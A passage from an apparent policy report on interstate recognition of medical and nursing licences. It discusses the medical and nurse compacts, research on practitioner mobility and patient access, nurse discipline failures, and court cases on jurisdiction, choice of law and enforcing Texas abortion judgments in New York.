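| Who pays | The physician pays $700 plus every state's fee | The nurse pays the home state's fee | The practitioner pays the recognising state's fee |
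| How a state leaves | It repeals the statute, with effect after a year | It repeals the statute, with effect after six months | It repeals or amends its own law, without notifying other states |

In every case, recognition lets a practitioner work in a second state but does not replace that state's practice rules. The state of Strict, from the earlier example, bars physicians from prescribing sleeping pills without an in-person examination. If Strict joined the medical compact, a physician from Lenient could get a Strict licence within weeks but would still have to examine patients there in person before prescribing the pills. The European rule would remove the examination requirement too.

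A lenient home state can therefore help a practitioner only at the point of entry, and the compacts leave little advantage there. The medical compact applies the same nine requirements everywhere, although some boards may check them less carefully than others. The nurse compact sets a common minimum and requires nurses to be licensed by the state where they live. Universal recognition leaves the most room for regulatory arbitrage. A person could qualify in the state with the easiest requirements, practise there for a year and then move to Arizona. Arizona's conditions would allow this, though Pennsylvania's equivalence test would not, and few people would go to that trouble to avoid an examination.

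The compacts are also much harder to change than a recognition law. An amendment to the medical compact takes effect only if every member state enacts it, so one state can block a revision that 43 others support. Arizona can rewrite its recognition law in a single legislative session, but it cannot require any other state to accept Arizona's practitioners.

### Why California and New York stayed out

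Six states remained outside the medical compact in August 2026: California, Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, South Carolina and Virginia. California and New York have also stayed out of the nurse compact. By August 2025, neither had enacted any of the compacts available for seventeen professions, according to a Council of State Governments tally in the ICNLCA report. Texas and Florida belong to both the medical and nurse compacts, so size alone does not explain why California and New York have stayed out.

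The commission lists abortion among the most common concerns about the medical compact. States with shield laws worry that joining would expose their physicians to action by boards in states that ban the procedure. The commission replies that, under the compact, medicine is practised where the patient is, so California law would still govern care for patients in California. It adds that no physician has been disciplined for actions governed by another state's medical practice act, and that no member board has reported needing to use a shield law to protect a physician licensed through the compact.

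This reply is persuasive about care within California, but less so about a California physician who also has a Texas licence. If Texas suspended that licence over abortion pills sent to a patient in Texas, the compact would automatically suspend the California licence for up to ninety days, though California could end the suspension early. IMLCC told California's staff that a member must copy another board's action only when the state of principal licence suspends or revokes a licence, but it did not mention the ninety-day suspension, which is also in the compact's text. There have been no cases so far, but the risk remains for physicians who choose to be licensed in both states.

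The commission has tried to ease these worries through its rules. Commenting on a proposal to change an earlier rule in support of state sovereignty, the Minnesota Medical Association (MMA) said the rule required every member to act against a physician whose state of principal licence had acted. The amendment history in IMLCC's *Rule on Coordinated Information System, Joint Investigations and Disciplinary Actions* (2023) shows that the commission revised parts of it in November 2022 "to reflect statutory requirements". However, a rule cannot remove the automatic suspensions, because they are in the statute that each member has enacted.

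Boards also worry about losing control over whom they license. The commission challenges them to name a physician they refused who met all nine requirements, and says that no board has yet done so. California's staff were concerned about the small number of applicants the state had refused, many of whom, they reported, now have licences in several other states. A refused application is not discipline against a licence, so such an applicant might well meet the nine requirements, and California would then have to license them.

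The record suggests that California could trust the other boards' checks. By the end of June 2026, boards had found 87 of 132,693 letters of qualification to be invalid, about one in 1,500. In 28 of those cases the physician lacked specialty certification, and in 12 the physician was under investigation or had been disciplined. However, these figures include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

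According to the commission, only Oregon's medical board actively opposes its state's membership, and five of the six states outside the compact have declined to hold discussions or hearings. California's board did hear the commission's case in May 2026. The Medical Board of California's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe the presentation as background for deciding whether to support joining, and members asked about much more than abortion.

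One member asked about standards of evidence, since 41 other states use a different standard from California's in disciplinary cases. California generally requires clear and convincing evidence before it takes away a physician's licence, while many states require only that misconduct be more likely than not. The commission answered that California would keep its own standard. It would do so in its own cases, but a decision made under another state's standard could still trigger an automatic suspension. Another member asked whether states with many physicians should have more votes. Each state has two commissioners, so California would have as many votes as Wyoming. A third member asked for evidence that the compact improves patient safety, and the commission acknowledged that it had never studied this.

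In Michigan, the state nurses' association and the union National Nurses United opposed a bill to join the nurse compact. The bill had passed the House and was waiting in the Senate in September 2025. Hospitals and the Michigan branch of the American Nurses Association supported it. Nurses' unions have argued that a multistate licence makes it easier for hospitals to bring in replacements during a strike, and that it lets in nurses who have not met the state's own requirements, such as continuing education. Supporters reply that the compact's uniform requirements set a common minimum and that the patient's state can still bar a dangerous nurse from practising there. This answers the concern about standards better than the one about strikes, because the compact is meant to make it easier for nurses to work across state lines.

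Some Illinois legislators sought a compromise through a bill that would have made employers require nurses with multistate licences to complete continuing education and supply demographic data. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul has repeatedly proposed joining the nurse compact through the state budget, but the legislature left the proposal out again in 2025.

Illinois and Michigan both belong to the medical compact but were still outside the nurse compact in March 2026. This may be partly because a state in the medical compact still licenses every physician who treats its residents and collects a fee for each licence, while a state in the nurse compact gives up the licensing and the fees for nurses who live in other member states.

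## What recognition did to mobility, access and patient safety

Compacts and recognition laws save practitioners fees, paperwork and waiting time. Economists have tested whether those savings change where nurses and physicians work, and whether patients benefit. For nurses, most measured effects are small or absent. Physicians seldom move because of recognition, though some add practices in other states. There is much less evidence on patient safety, and much of it comes from journalists who reviewed nurses' disciplinary records around 2010.

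### Nurses and the price of a second licence

A nurse will take a job across the state line if the extra pay is more than the extra cost of commuting plus the cost of a licence. Suppose a hospital across the line pays $2,000 a year more and the drive costs $1,900. With a $250 licence fee, the nurse would lose $150 in the first year by taking the job. If a compact removes the fee, the nurse would gain $100. A nurse who would gain $5,000 will cross the line with or without a compact, so the compact changes the decision only for nurses who would gain or lose little by crossing.

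In *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, DePasquale and Stange (2016) tested this reasoning on the original nurse compact. They used census and survey records from 1990 to 2012 on more than 1.8 million health workers, about 38 per cent of them nurses. States had joined the compact at different times, so they could compare nurses in states that had joined with those in states that had not. They then subtracted the same difference for physicians, medical assistants and other health workers, whom the compact does not cover. If employment rose by one percentage point more in the joining states for both nurses and other health workers, the estimated effect of the compact would be zero, because the cause was probably a local boom in health care.

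Economists found that the nurse licensing compact had no detectable effect on nurses' employment, hours, earnings or likelihood of working in another state. The estimate for the share of nurses in the labour force was precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.6 percentage points. They also found no increase in cross-border work in 189 border counties, where the compact should matter most because nurses can drive to another member state. Hospitals' staffing records showed no increase in nurses either. However, nurses' commutes grew by about 3.6 per cent after their state joined, though not in the border counties, and hours worked rose in some versions of the border analysis.

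Shakya, Ghosh and Norris also used the different dates on which states joined the compact, but reached a different conclusion. They calculated that compact nurses are 11 per cent more likely to move and work in other compact states, according to Brookings' *Nurse licensure compacts before, during, and after COVID*.

Both results could be right, partly because an 11 per cent increase in a small number is very small. If 2 in every 100 nurses moved to another state each year, an 11 per cent increase would raise that to about 2.2. DePasquale and Stange warn that moves are so rare that an effect on them is hard to detect. Among the fifth of workers most likely to move, mainly young people without children, their first estimate was a sizeable increase of 1.5 percentage points on a base of 5.7 per cent. It was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and it shrank once they subtracted the change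 among other health workers.

A compact may also change where nurses go without changing how many move. A nurse who leaves Texas for Arizona instead of California adds to the moves between compact states, but not to the total. Brookings also summarises a study by Johnson and Kleiner, which found that the compact reduced moves from member states to non-members, and one by Ghani, which suggests that it might have increased them. This explanation is therefore only a possibility.

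A study that ends in 2012 probably misses much of the compact's later use. According to Brookings, only 1.6 per cent of compact nurses were working in another compact state in 2008. By 2020 almost a quarter of registered nurses held a multistate licence, though some may not have used it to practise in another state. The study's census data also miss nursing by telephone, because the census records a nurse who calls Pennsylvania patients from New Jersey as working in New Jersey.

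The compact therefore did little in its first twelve years to increase the supply of nurses, although that was one of its original aims. It may have made some member states more attractive to nurses who were moving anyway.

### Physicians add practices but rarely move

In *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*, the economists Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons followed 145,012 physicians through Medicare's public directory from 2014 to 2020. Each physician had a single practice location in 2014, which they treated as the physician's home. They compared physicians whose home state joined the medical compact with those whose home state did not.

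The paper's detailed results show growth of 3.15 per cent in all practice locations, including new ones in the physician's own state, although its abstract reports 3 per cent more out-of-state practices. The effect on out-of-state work is three to five extra practices for every 100 physicians. Only 2 or 3 per cent of the physicians in the sample practised in more than one state, so this would be a large relative increase from a very low base.

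Two findings make it harder to credit the compact with all of this growth. Physicians from member states also added practices in states outside the compact, where membership does not speed up licensing. Growth was also greater among physicians in the interior of a state than among those near a border. Deyo and colleagues suggest that a physician who has set up billing with a multistate hospital group can add more states cheaply, and that many physicians near borders already had a second licence. But the same pattern would appear if hospital groups were expanding in the states that joined early. The sample also leaves out physicians who dropped out of the directory, and the economists advise readers to rely on the direction of their results, not the size.

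Zhou, Li and Burtch, in *Healthcare across Boundaries*, counted licences using a federal database to which drug companies must report their payments to physicians. Each report lists up to five of the physician's state licences. The study covered 139,696 physicians between 2013 and 2018. In the compact's first two years of operation, membership raised the average number of licences per physician by 0.015, from about 1.4, or one extra licence for every 67 physicians.

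The increase came from urban physicians. Their Medicare payments rose by 1.9 per cent after their state joined, while rural physicians' payments fell by 5.6 per cent and rural hospitals lost 3.2 per cent of their patients. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rural patients switched to seeing urban physicians by video, since they found no such losses among rural physicians in counties with poor broadband. If they are right, the compact gave rural patients more choice but drew them away from the local hospital, which also provides emergency care that video calls cannot replace. However, one extra licence for every 67 physicians seems too few to have moved that many patients, so other changes in rural medicine probably account for part of the loss.

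### Universal recognition and the residency condition

Universal recognition covers physicians from every state, including those who cannot use the compact. *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?* (Oh and Kleiner, 2025) looks for an effect of recognition among the eleven states that had joined the medical compact in 2015. It compares Idaho, Montana and South Dakota, which later recognised physicians' licences from all states, with the other eight. The data came from a national telephone survey that asked adults whether they had a personal doctor and whether cost had kept them from seeing a doctor.

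After recognition, the share of adults aged 25 to 64 with a personal doctor rose by about 6 percentage points relative to the comparison states, and the gain later settled at 3 or 4 points, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* (2025). Fewer people said cost had kept them from seeing a doctor, but this result was not statistically significant under one of the alternative methods Oh and Kleiner tried. The main analysis showed no clear change in routine check-ups.

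Oh and Kleiner did not detect an increase in physicians moving to the three states. They did find more physicians working in two or more states, at least in some periods. They attribute this partly to non-compete agreements, which bind between 37 and 45 per cent of American physicians and stop them from taking extra work near their employer. A physician who wants more hours can work in another state without breaking the agreement or moving.

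If recognition improves access through physicians who stay in their home states, a law that helps only new residents should do little for access. Oh and Kleiner tested this on the states that joined the compact in 2016. Arizona, Kansas, Mississippi and New Hampshire recognised physicians' licences, and all but New Hampshire required residency. They found no clear effect on access in this group. The result fits their explanation, but the test is weak because only Connecticut and Colorado were left for comparison and New Hampshire was grouped with the three states that required residency.

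The main result also depends on three thinly populated states during a pandemic. For 6 in every 100 adults to gain a doctor because of recognition, out-of-state physicians would have had to take on a great many new patients within a few years. But Oh and Kleiner got similar results when they compared the three states only with Iowa, Utah and Wyoming, nearby states whose recognition laws excluded physicians. Recognition without a residency condition probably improved access, but by less than the headline estimate.

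### Who used the pandemic waivers

During the pandemic, almost every state temporarily made it easier for out-of-state physicians to treat its residents. The waivers show what patients do when licensing rules mostly don't stop them from seeing those physicians. Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues (2022), in *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined all claims in the traditional Medicare programme for the first half of 2021. Of 8.4 million patients who had a telemedicine visit, 422,547, or 5 per cent, had at least one with a clinician in another state.

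Most out-of-state telemedicine visits were local. Patients who lived within 15 miles of a state border made up a third of telemedicine patients but had 57 per cent of the out-of-state visits. In the District of Columbia, 38.5 per cent of telemedicine visits were out of state, and more than nine in ten of those were with clinicians in Maryland or Virginia. In California, 1 per cent were out of state. In about 63 per cent of out-of-state visits, the patient and clinician had met in person within roughly the previous two years.

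Almost 10 per cent of telemedicine visits for cancer care crossed a state line, an exception to the local pattern. Rural patients also used out-of-state telemedicine more than other patients did, probably because they live far from specialist hospitals.

Mehrotra and colleagues infer that compacts between neighbouring states would do about as much for patients as a national licence. That inference is fair for the period they studied, when the waivers were temporary. But permanent recognition might produce more long-distance care than the waivers did, because a telemedicine company has little reason to build a national service on rules that may lapse within months. The study also relied mainly on home addresses, which miss many travelling patients, and it did not measure patients' health. Its main pattern would not apply to AI services, whose users have rarely met the provider in person.

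### Nurses who kept clean licences

In 2007 a hospital in Wausau, Wisconsin, dismissed a nurse for stealing a powerful painkiller and reported him to the state board and the police. His multistate licence stayed valid while the board investigated, and he used it to get a job at a hospital in New Bern, North Carolina. That hospital dismissed him in April 2008 after finding that he had signed out another painkiller dozens of times without a physician's order. North Carolina barred him about six months later. Wisconsin didn't revoke his licence until January 2009, and until then he could have worked in any of the other member states.

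ProPublica's *Troubled nurses skip from state to state under compact* (July 2010) examined disciplinary actions by five of the 24 states then in the compact. It found about four dozen nurses whose home licence had stayed clean for months or longer after another member state barred them. Some of the delay came from legal protections, since a board cannot punish a nurse who has had no chance to answer the charges. Some states also lacked the power to suspend a licence immediately, and some sent nurses with addictions to confidential recovery programmes before starting discipline.

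The head of Alabama's nursing board, which was then outside the compact, argued that the compact multiplied such mistakes. Under separate licensing, she said, a state's error affects only that state, whereas a compact state that is slow to act leaves a nurse free to work across nearly half the country. Joey Ridenour, who chaired the compact's board, replied that the compact had made states share information faster and that very few compact nurses faced discipline outside their home states. But the compact's officials did not track how often home states acted on misconduct their nurses committed in other states. Ten member states had disciplined three or fewer visiting nurses in a decade, which could mean either that there was little misconduct or that states were not checking for it.

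Separate licences had not contained the problem either in California, which has never belonged to the nurse compact. Some months earlier, ProPublica and the *Los Angeles Times* had compared the names of the state's 350,000 nurses with a national disciplinary database. They found at least 643 who had been sanctioned in other states, including 177 who had surrendered a licence or had one revoked, suspended or denied. The state later checked and found 3,500 nurses, about one in a hundred, who had kept clean California licences after being disciplined elsewhere.

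Under separate licensing, each board has to discover a problem and act on it. One nurse surrendered a Florida licence in 2000 after a positive cocaine test, and the five other states that had licensed the nurse took eight years to respond. Florida revoked another nurse's licence in October 2004 over the death of a child. It did not tell Connecticut, where the nurse was also licensed, and Connecticut relied on the nurse's own statement that no other state had taken action. In May 2005 a second child died in the nurse's care in Connecticut.

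Boards could have found most of this information in seconds. States had to report discipline to a federal database, but nursing boards consulted it fewer than 300 times in 2007 and 2008 combined, partly because it charged a fee. A free database run by the boards' national council lacked full lists of licensed nurses from 13 states, so other boards could not tell whom to warn. Weber and Ornstein (2010), in *Hundreds of nurses have been punished by other states*, point out that California had a financial reason to withhold its list. It charged nurses $60 to confirm their records to another state and earned nearly $1 million from this in fiscal 2009. Louisiana gave up similar income when it submitted its list and immediately began to discover more discipline against its nurses.

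### What the boards changed

California began asking nurses about discipline in other states when they renewed their licences, and promised to check every licensee against the council's database by the end of March 2010. The compact's stricter entry requirements took effect only in 2018. Ohio's board had stayed out partly because most member states did not share Ohio's ban on applicants with certain serious convictions, such as murder and rape, but the state joined in January 2023.

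These reforms affect who gets a multistate licence more than how quickly a state takes it away. A member state's ban on a visiting nurse still applies only within that state, and the nurse can work elsewhere until the home state acts. The medical compact partly closes this gap with automatic ninety-day suspensions. If the same rule had applied to nurses in 2008, North Carolina's ban would have stopped the Wisconsin nurse from working in any member state, at least temporarily. The rule would not have helped in the months before the ban, while both boards were investigating.

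### Do practitioners choose the easiest board?

Critics of recognition have long feared that practitioners would qualify wherever it was easiest. In 1999 the attorney general of Kansas advised that the state could not legally join the nurse compact, because another member might license nurses after "a correspondence course in aroma therapy" and Kansas would have to let them practice there. No state did anything like that, and nurses in every state already took the same national examination.

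Physicians who use the medical compact do not appear to shop around for a state board. They must have a real link to the state that checks their qualifications, and Deyo and colleagues cite figures from the compact's commission showing that this link is most often residence. Zhou and colleagues found that physicians with a disciplinary record were less likely than others to add licences after their state joined. That result is only weakly significant, and the compact's rules may explain it, since they exclude anyone with a history of discipline, who must instead apply to each state in the ordinary way.

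If practitioners were exploiting universal recognition in this way, first licences would be concentrated in the states with the easiest requirements, and their holders would transfer a year or so later. Oh and Kleiner found no increase in physicians moving to the states they studied, which is some evidence against this. But they did not examine where physicians obtained their first licences, and the result might differ for an occupation with less uniform training than medicine.

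The nurses in ProPublica's reports kept using licences they already held from boards that were slow to act or did not know what had happened elsewhere. They had not picked a lenient board. The slowest board was more dangerous for patients than the most lenient one.

### Does recognition lower the quality of care?

The case histories show that patients were harmed when boards failed to share information, but not whether recognition made this more or less common. The count of four dozen nurses in five states comes with no total from which to calculate a rate, and in the California cases the same failure occurred without a compact.

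Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing how the medical compact affected patients' outcomes. After a state joined, its rural hospitals each recorded 1.24 fewer pneumonia deaths a year, a drop of about 8 per cent relative to the average hospital. Urban hospitals recorded slightly more deaths, and the share of their patients who gave them the top rating fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that staff had more time for each patient in rural hospitals and less in urban ones.

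The rural improvement may not reflect better care. The researchers counted deaths rather than calculating a death rate, and rural hospitals were treating fewer patients, which would lower the count even if care stayed the same. The analysis adjusted for each hospital's patient numbers in the previous year, not the current one. Zhou and colleagues also counted deaths by county of residence, which avoids this problem, and found that rural deaths fell by between 8 and 15.5 per cent for six of seven chronic diseases. But no licensing reform is likely to cut deaths from Alzheimer's disease by roughly 15 per cent within two years, so something else must have differed between the two groups of states. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign of widespread harm but does not show that the compact saved lives.

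None of these studies compares complaints about out-of-state practitioners with complaints about local ones. A useful comparison would need complaints per thousand visits for each group, with similar patients and specialties. Medical boards could attempt it, because they know which physicians hold licences through the compact. Nursing boards would find it harder, since they often do not know which out-of-state nurses are working in their state.

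## Which state's law applies when states disagree

A medical board can suspend a physician but cannot compensate an injured patient, so the patient has to sue. When the physician works in another state, the two states may disagree about whether the patient can recover any damages.

Such a lawsuit can require three decisions. A court must decide whether it has power over the defendant (personal jurisdiction). It must then use its choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law governs. If the patient wins and the physician's money is in another state, the courts there must decide whether to enforce the judgment. A physician can lose on one point and win on another. For example, a Washington court might have the power to hear a claim against an Idaho physician but decide it under Idaho law.

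### Power over a physician who stayed at home

In *Wright v. Yackley* (1972), a South Dakota physician prescribed a patient drugs with unlimited refills. After she moved to Idaho, he sent copies of the original prescriptions to a pharmacy there at her request. She later sued him in Idaho, alleging that the drugs had injured her. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of her case.

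The court held only that Idaho had no power over the physician, because his one link with Idaho was the patient's own decision to move there. It did not decide whether he had been careless or which state's malpractice law applied. If a physician could be sued wherever a patient took a prescription, malpractice would become what the court called a "portable tort". In *Cook v. GD Searle & Co., Inc* (1979), a federal court in Iowa listed three similar cases from the 1970s. In each, a patient treated in one state suffered the harm in another and could not sue the provider in the second state.

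*Wright* is still good law, but the same appeals court has read it narrowly. In *Cubbage v. Merchant* (1984), it let a California patient sue an Arizona hospital in California. More than a quarter of the hospital's patients were Californians, and the hospital advertised in California telephone listings and took payment from a California public insurance programme.

The court went further in February 2026. Susan Cox lived in Albion, Washington, less than 20 miles from Moscow, Idaho, where Patricia Marciano began treating her for spinal pain in 2016. Marciano practised only in Idaho, but at Cox's request she sent prescriptions, including opioids, to pharmacies in Pullman, Washington. Cox died of an overdose in 2022, and her husband and estate filed suit in Washington against Marciano and Gritman Medical Center. The trial court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

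The appeals court reversed that decision. Forrest (2026) explained in *Cox v. Gritman Medical Center* that a court may hear a case against an out-of-state defendant if the defendant deliberately dealt with the state, the claim relates to those dealings, and a trial there would be fair. Both defendants had dealt deliberately with Washington. Marciano had known for six years that Cox lived there and had repeatedly sent prescriptions there under Washington's rules. Gritman advertised on both sides of the border and accepted Washington's Medicaid. Forrest added that providers who want to avoid such suits can require patients to fill their prescriptions in Idaho.

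Marciano also objected that Washington law protects physicians less than Idaho law does. Forrest answered that jurisdiction and choice of law are different matters, and that Idaho law "may well govern" the case even in a Washington court. In a footnote, she wrote that the difference had no doubt contributed to the defendants' choice to operate only on the Idaho side. That is regulatory arbitrage on a small scale, and it may have partly worked, since Idaho law may still protect the defendants even though they have to defend the case in Washington.

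A physician who treats patients by video has a weaker defence than either Marciano or the physician in *Wright*, because the video physician is supposed to check where the patient is at every visit and chooses to go ahead knowing the location.

### Three tests for choosing the law

Suppose Lenient, one of the two states in the earlier example, limits damages for pain and suffering, and Strict does not. A patient who lives in Strict drives to Lenient for an operation, goes home, and a week later bleeds internally because of the surgeon's mistake. The patient sues in Strict, and the court there has jurisdiction. Strict's choice-of-law test determines whether the limit applies.

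The oldest test applies the law of the place of injury, which courts usually define as the place of the last event needed to make the defendant liable. New Mexico follows this "place-of-the-wrong" rule, though its Court of Appeals noted in *Montaño v. Frezza* that some other states have adopted a newer approach. The rule is easy to apply to a car crash but less helpful for the surgical patient, because the surgeon made the bad stitch in Lenient and the bleeding began in Strict. A court would apply Strict's law if it treated the bleeding as the injury, and Lenient's if it treated the stitch as the injury.

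Under the newer approach, courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, the American Law Institute's 1971 summary of the subject, sets out this approach, and Washington is among the states that use it. The court considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship was centred. It weighs these links by their importance to the issue rather than counting them. In the example, the surgeon, the operation and the relationship were all in Lenient. The place of injury normally gets extra weight in personal injury cases, but Lenient's law would probably still apply because the patient chose to go there for care.

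A court can also compare the states' interests, as California's courts do, starting with the purpose of each rule. Lenient limits damages to protect its physicians and keep their insurance affordable, and Strict allows full damages so that injured residents are compensated. Both purposes apply here, so the laws really do conflict, and the court asks which state's policy would suffer more if its law were not applied. Lenient has a good argument that its limit would mean little if visiting patients could escape it by going home. That argument would be much weaker if the surgeon were also from Strict and had merely rented an operating room in Lenient, since Lenient would have no physician of its own to protect.

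Suppose the patient never leaves home and the physician in Lenient prescribes the wrong drug by video. The injury and the patient's half of the consultation both happen in Strict. All three tests become more likely to select Strict's law, though the most-significant-relationship test could still select either state's. A physician who sets up in Lenient for its limit on damages can therefore rely on that limit more safely for patients who drive there than for patients seen by video.

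Whichever test it uses, a court may refuse to apply another state's law that seriously offends its own state's public policy. The best-known case about patients who travel for care centred on this exception.

### A New Mexico patient in Lubbock

Kimberly Montaño lived in New Mexico and believed she needed weight-loss surgery, which she could not afford without insurance. The only surgeon her insurer would cover was Eldo Frezza, who worked in Lubbock, Texas. According to Justia's summary of *Montano v. Frezza* (2017), he was a professor and chief of bariatric surgery at Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center. Montaño later sued him for malpractice in New Mexico.

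Because Texas Tech is a public university, Frezza was a state employee. The Texas Tort Claims Act bars suits against government employees for what they do within their jobs, so applying Texas law would end the claim against him, as the New Mexico Court of Appeals observed in 2015. That court applied New Mexico law instead. It considered the Texas rule contrary to New Mexico's policy of giving injured patients a fuller remedy, according to ACEP Now (2017), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians.

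Physicians' groups warned that Texas providers would start turning New Mexicans away. The American Medical Association (AMA) and several state medical societies filed a brief supporting Frezza. The main evidence in AMA's *State's top court deals blow to medical liability forum shopping* is that half a dozen counties in eastern New Mexico had no cardiologist, neurologist or orthopaedic surgeon, among other specialists, so patients had to travel to West Texas. ACEP Now reported that more than half a million eastern New Mexicans rely on Lubbock's physicians. That figure looks far too high, since the New Mexico counties bordering Texas to the east together have well under half a million residents.

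New Mexicans did depend on Lubbock, but the warning was a prediction about how physicians and their insurers would react. It applies mainly to planned care. Federal law requires hospital emergency departments to treat anyone with an emergency, so emergency physicians could not protect themselves by refusing New Mexicans. Merrill had made a related argument in *Wright*, that a state's main interest is in its residents' access to care wherever they travel, rather than in protecting them from out-of-state physicians.

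In *Montaño v. Frezza* (March 2017), the New Mexico Supreme Court overturned the decision and ordered the claim dismissed. It relied on comity, under which New Mexico courts presume that they should respect another state's law because cooperation between states is valuable. That presumption gives way only if the other state's law offends New Mexico's public policy, and the court did not find the Texas rule offensive enough.

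The ruling is narrower than the AMA suggested when it presented the result as a defeat for forum shopping, the practice of suing wherever the law is most favourable. It concerned a state's immunity from suit, which a Lubbock surgeon in private practice does not have. Texas also caps pain-and-suffering damages against physicians at $250,000, but the court did not need to decide whether a New Mexico court must apply that cap to a private surgeon. Because it settled the case on comity, it also did not decide the place-of-the-wrong question.

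In 2016, while the appeal was pending, New Mexico's legislature passed a statute to uphold agreements in which a patient and an out-of-state provider choose in advance the law and courts of the provider's state. A private surgeon in Lubbock could then ask a New Mexican to sign such an agreement before an operation, and would not have to guess how a court would later rule on comity. These agreements suit planned surgery better than emergencies, when a patient may be in no condition to sign. Patients who sign give up rights that New Mexico law would have provided, and a patient whose insurer covers only one surgeon, as Montaño's did, has little choice about signing.

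### When states refuse to cooperate

Texas and New Mexico disagreed about how much an injured patient should recover. States that disagree about whether the care is a crime are much less willing to defer to each other. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court let each state regulate abortion. Some states then banned it, and others passed shield laws to protect practitioners who prescribe abortion pills by telehealth to patients in states with bans.

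These shield laws treat care as taking place where the provider is, which departs from the usual American rule. New York protects "legally protected health activity" in the state, including when a physician in New York prescribes for a patient in Texas. Abortion opponents reply that the abortion happens where the patient takes the pills (The 19th, 2025). New York is not consistent about this, since a Texas physician would ordinarily need a New York licence to treat a New Yorker by video.

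In December 2024 Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in Ulster County, New York, for prescribing abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. The state alleged that Carpenter had performed an illegal abortion and practised medicine in Texas without a licence. She did not respond, so in February 2025 the Texas court entered a default judgment against her. It ordered her to stop prescribing the pills to Texans and to pay a $100,000 civil penalty plus about $13,000 in fees and costs.

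To collect the money, Texas needed a New York court to adopt the judgment. In March 2025 it sent the papers to Taylor Bruck, the acting county clerk, who refused to file them. Bruck relied on section 837-x of New York's Executive Law, which forbids state and local employees to use public resources to help anyone impose liability for protected health activity. Texas tried again in July, and Bruck refused again. Texas then sued him, arguing that a clerk must file the papers and let a judge decide their legal effect.

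Justice David Gandin dismissed that suit on 31 October 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas v. Bruck*, he held that section 837-x covers every local government employee and every use of public resources, so it covers a clerk who files a judgment. He also found that no challenge to the section's constitutionality was before him, so his decision leaves open whether the Constitution requires New York to enforce the judgment.

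Louisiana used criminal law instead. In January 2025 a grand jury there indicted Carpenter for providing abortion pills to a Louisiana patient. The state also issued a warrant for the patient's mother, as SCOCAblog's *A federal rule change could moot interstate battles over mifepristone* recounts. Governor Kathy Hochul refused to send Carpenter to Louisiana for trial. A year later a Louisiana grand jury indicted Remy Coeytaux, a California physician, on similar charges, and Governor Gavin Newsom also refused to send him.

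The governors have a reasonable legal basis for refusing extradition. The Constitution requires a state to hand over a person who has fled from justice in another state, and a physician who was never in Louisiana did not flee from it. Newsom's office argued that a governor has discretion when the alleged conduct occurred in the governor's own state, according to California Insider's *California Rejects Louisiana's Request to Extradite Doctor Who Mailed Abortion Pills*.

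In *Hageseth*, the 2007 case of the Colorado psychiatrist, California's courts accepted that the state could try him. Louisiana now claims the same power over Coeytaux, and California is on the other side. Newsom's refusal does not contradict *Hageseth*, which did not address whether Colorado had to hand the psychiatrist over. But the refusal shows that the power to try a provider is of little use when the provider's home state will not help. If Carpenter and Coeytaux travel, another state might still arrest them and send them to Louisiana.

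Such a dispute can also end with a provider leaving a state. In 2023, Texas demanded information from Seattle Children's Hospital about gender-affirming care for Texas residents, and the hospital challenged the demand, partly under Washington's shield law. In an April 2024 settlement, Texas withdrew the demand and the hospital agreed not to do business in Texas.

### Must New York enforce the Texas judgment?

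The Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to respect the laws and court judgments of the others, but the duty is much weaker for laws than for judgments. A New York court hearing its own case can usually apply New York law even if Texas has a law on the same subject. Once a Texas court with power over the defendant has given a final judgment, New York must normally enforce it, even if it disagrees with the result. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court required Mississippi to honour a Missouri judgment on a gambling debt, although the gambling had taken place in Mississippi, where it was a crime.

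Texas relied on this rule in its *Petitioner's Memorandum of Law Opposing Respondent's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It cited *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), in which the Supreme Court wrote that its decisions support "no roving 'public policy exception'" for judgments. Under this rule, New York's objection to abortion bans would be irrelevant.

Bruck's lawyers answered that the judgment is penal, meaning that it punishes, and that no state has to carry out another's punishments. The exception goes back to *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), under which a law is penal if it redresses a wrong to the public rather than to an individual. The Network for Public Health Law points out that even a judgment from a civil suit can be penal under this definition. In 2011 Nevada's supreme court relied on the exception when it refused to enforce a California city's judgment against a billboard company.

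Texas replied that the Supreme Court has never applied the exception to a civil judgment for money, and quoted a 1943 decision, *Magnolia Petroleum v. Hunt*, in which the Court knew of "no such exception". But *Magnolia* was about compensation for an injured worker, not a penalty payable to a state. Texas itself also quoted a 1935 passage in which the Court expressly left open whether states must enforce a judgment for a penalty.

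Texas also replied that the $100,000 compensates for a harm. It used a three-part test from two federal appeals courts, which ask whether the suit redresses an individual or a public wrong, who receives the money, and whether the amount is out of proportion to the harm. Texas identified the fetus as the individual victim and cited awards of $125,000 in Illinois and $250,000 in Hawaii for the death of an unborn child. It explained that the state collects the money because a parent who wanted the abortion would not sue.

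New York has the better argument about the money. The Texas attorney general brought the suit, a statute calls the payment a civil penalty, and Texas keeps it, whereas the awards in Illinois and Hawaii went to families. The explanation of why no parent would sue is plausible, but a payment to the state still doesn't compensate anyone.

The order to stop prescribing is harder to classify. Texas argued that an injunction governs future conduct and so cannot be a punishment, and *Baker* confirms that the Full Faith and Credit Clause covers injunctions. *Baker* also leaves the method of enforcement to the enforcing state and limits an injunction's reach. The Court held that a Michigan order could not stop a witness from testifying in Missouri. To enforce Texas's injunction, a New York court would have to order a New York physician to stop work that New York permits and protects.

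Carpenter could also contest the Texas court's power over her. A defendant who never appeared can usually raise that objection when the winner tries to collect. Texas noted that Bruck had not raised it and probably could not on her behalf. The objection may not help Carpenter much, because the physician in *Wright* sent prescriptions to a patient who had moved, whereas Texas alleges that Carpenter provided pills to a patient who was in Texas all along.

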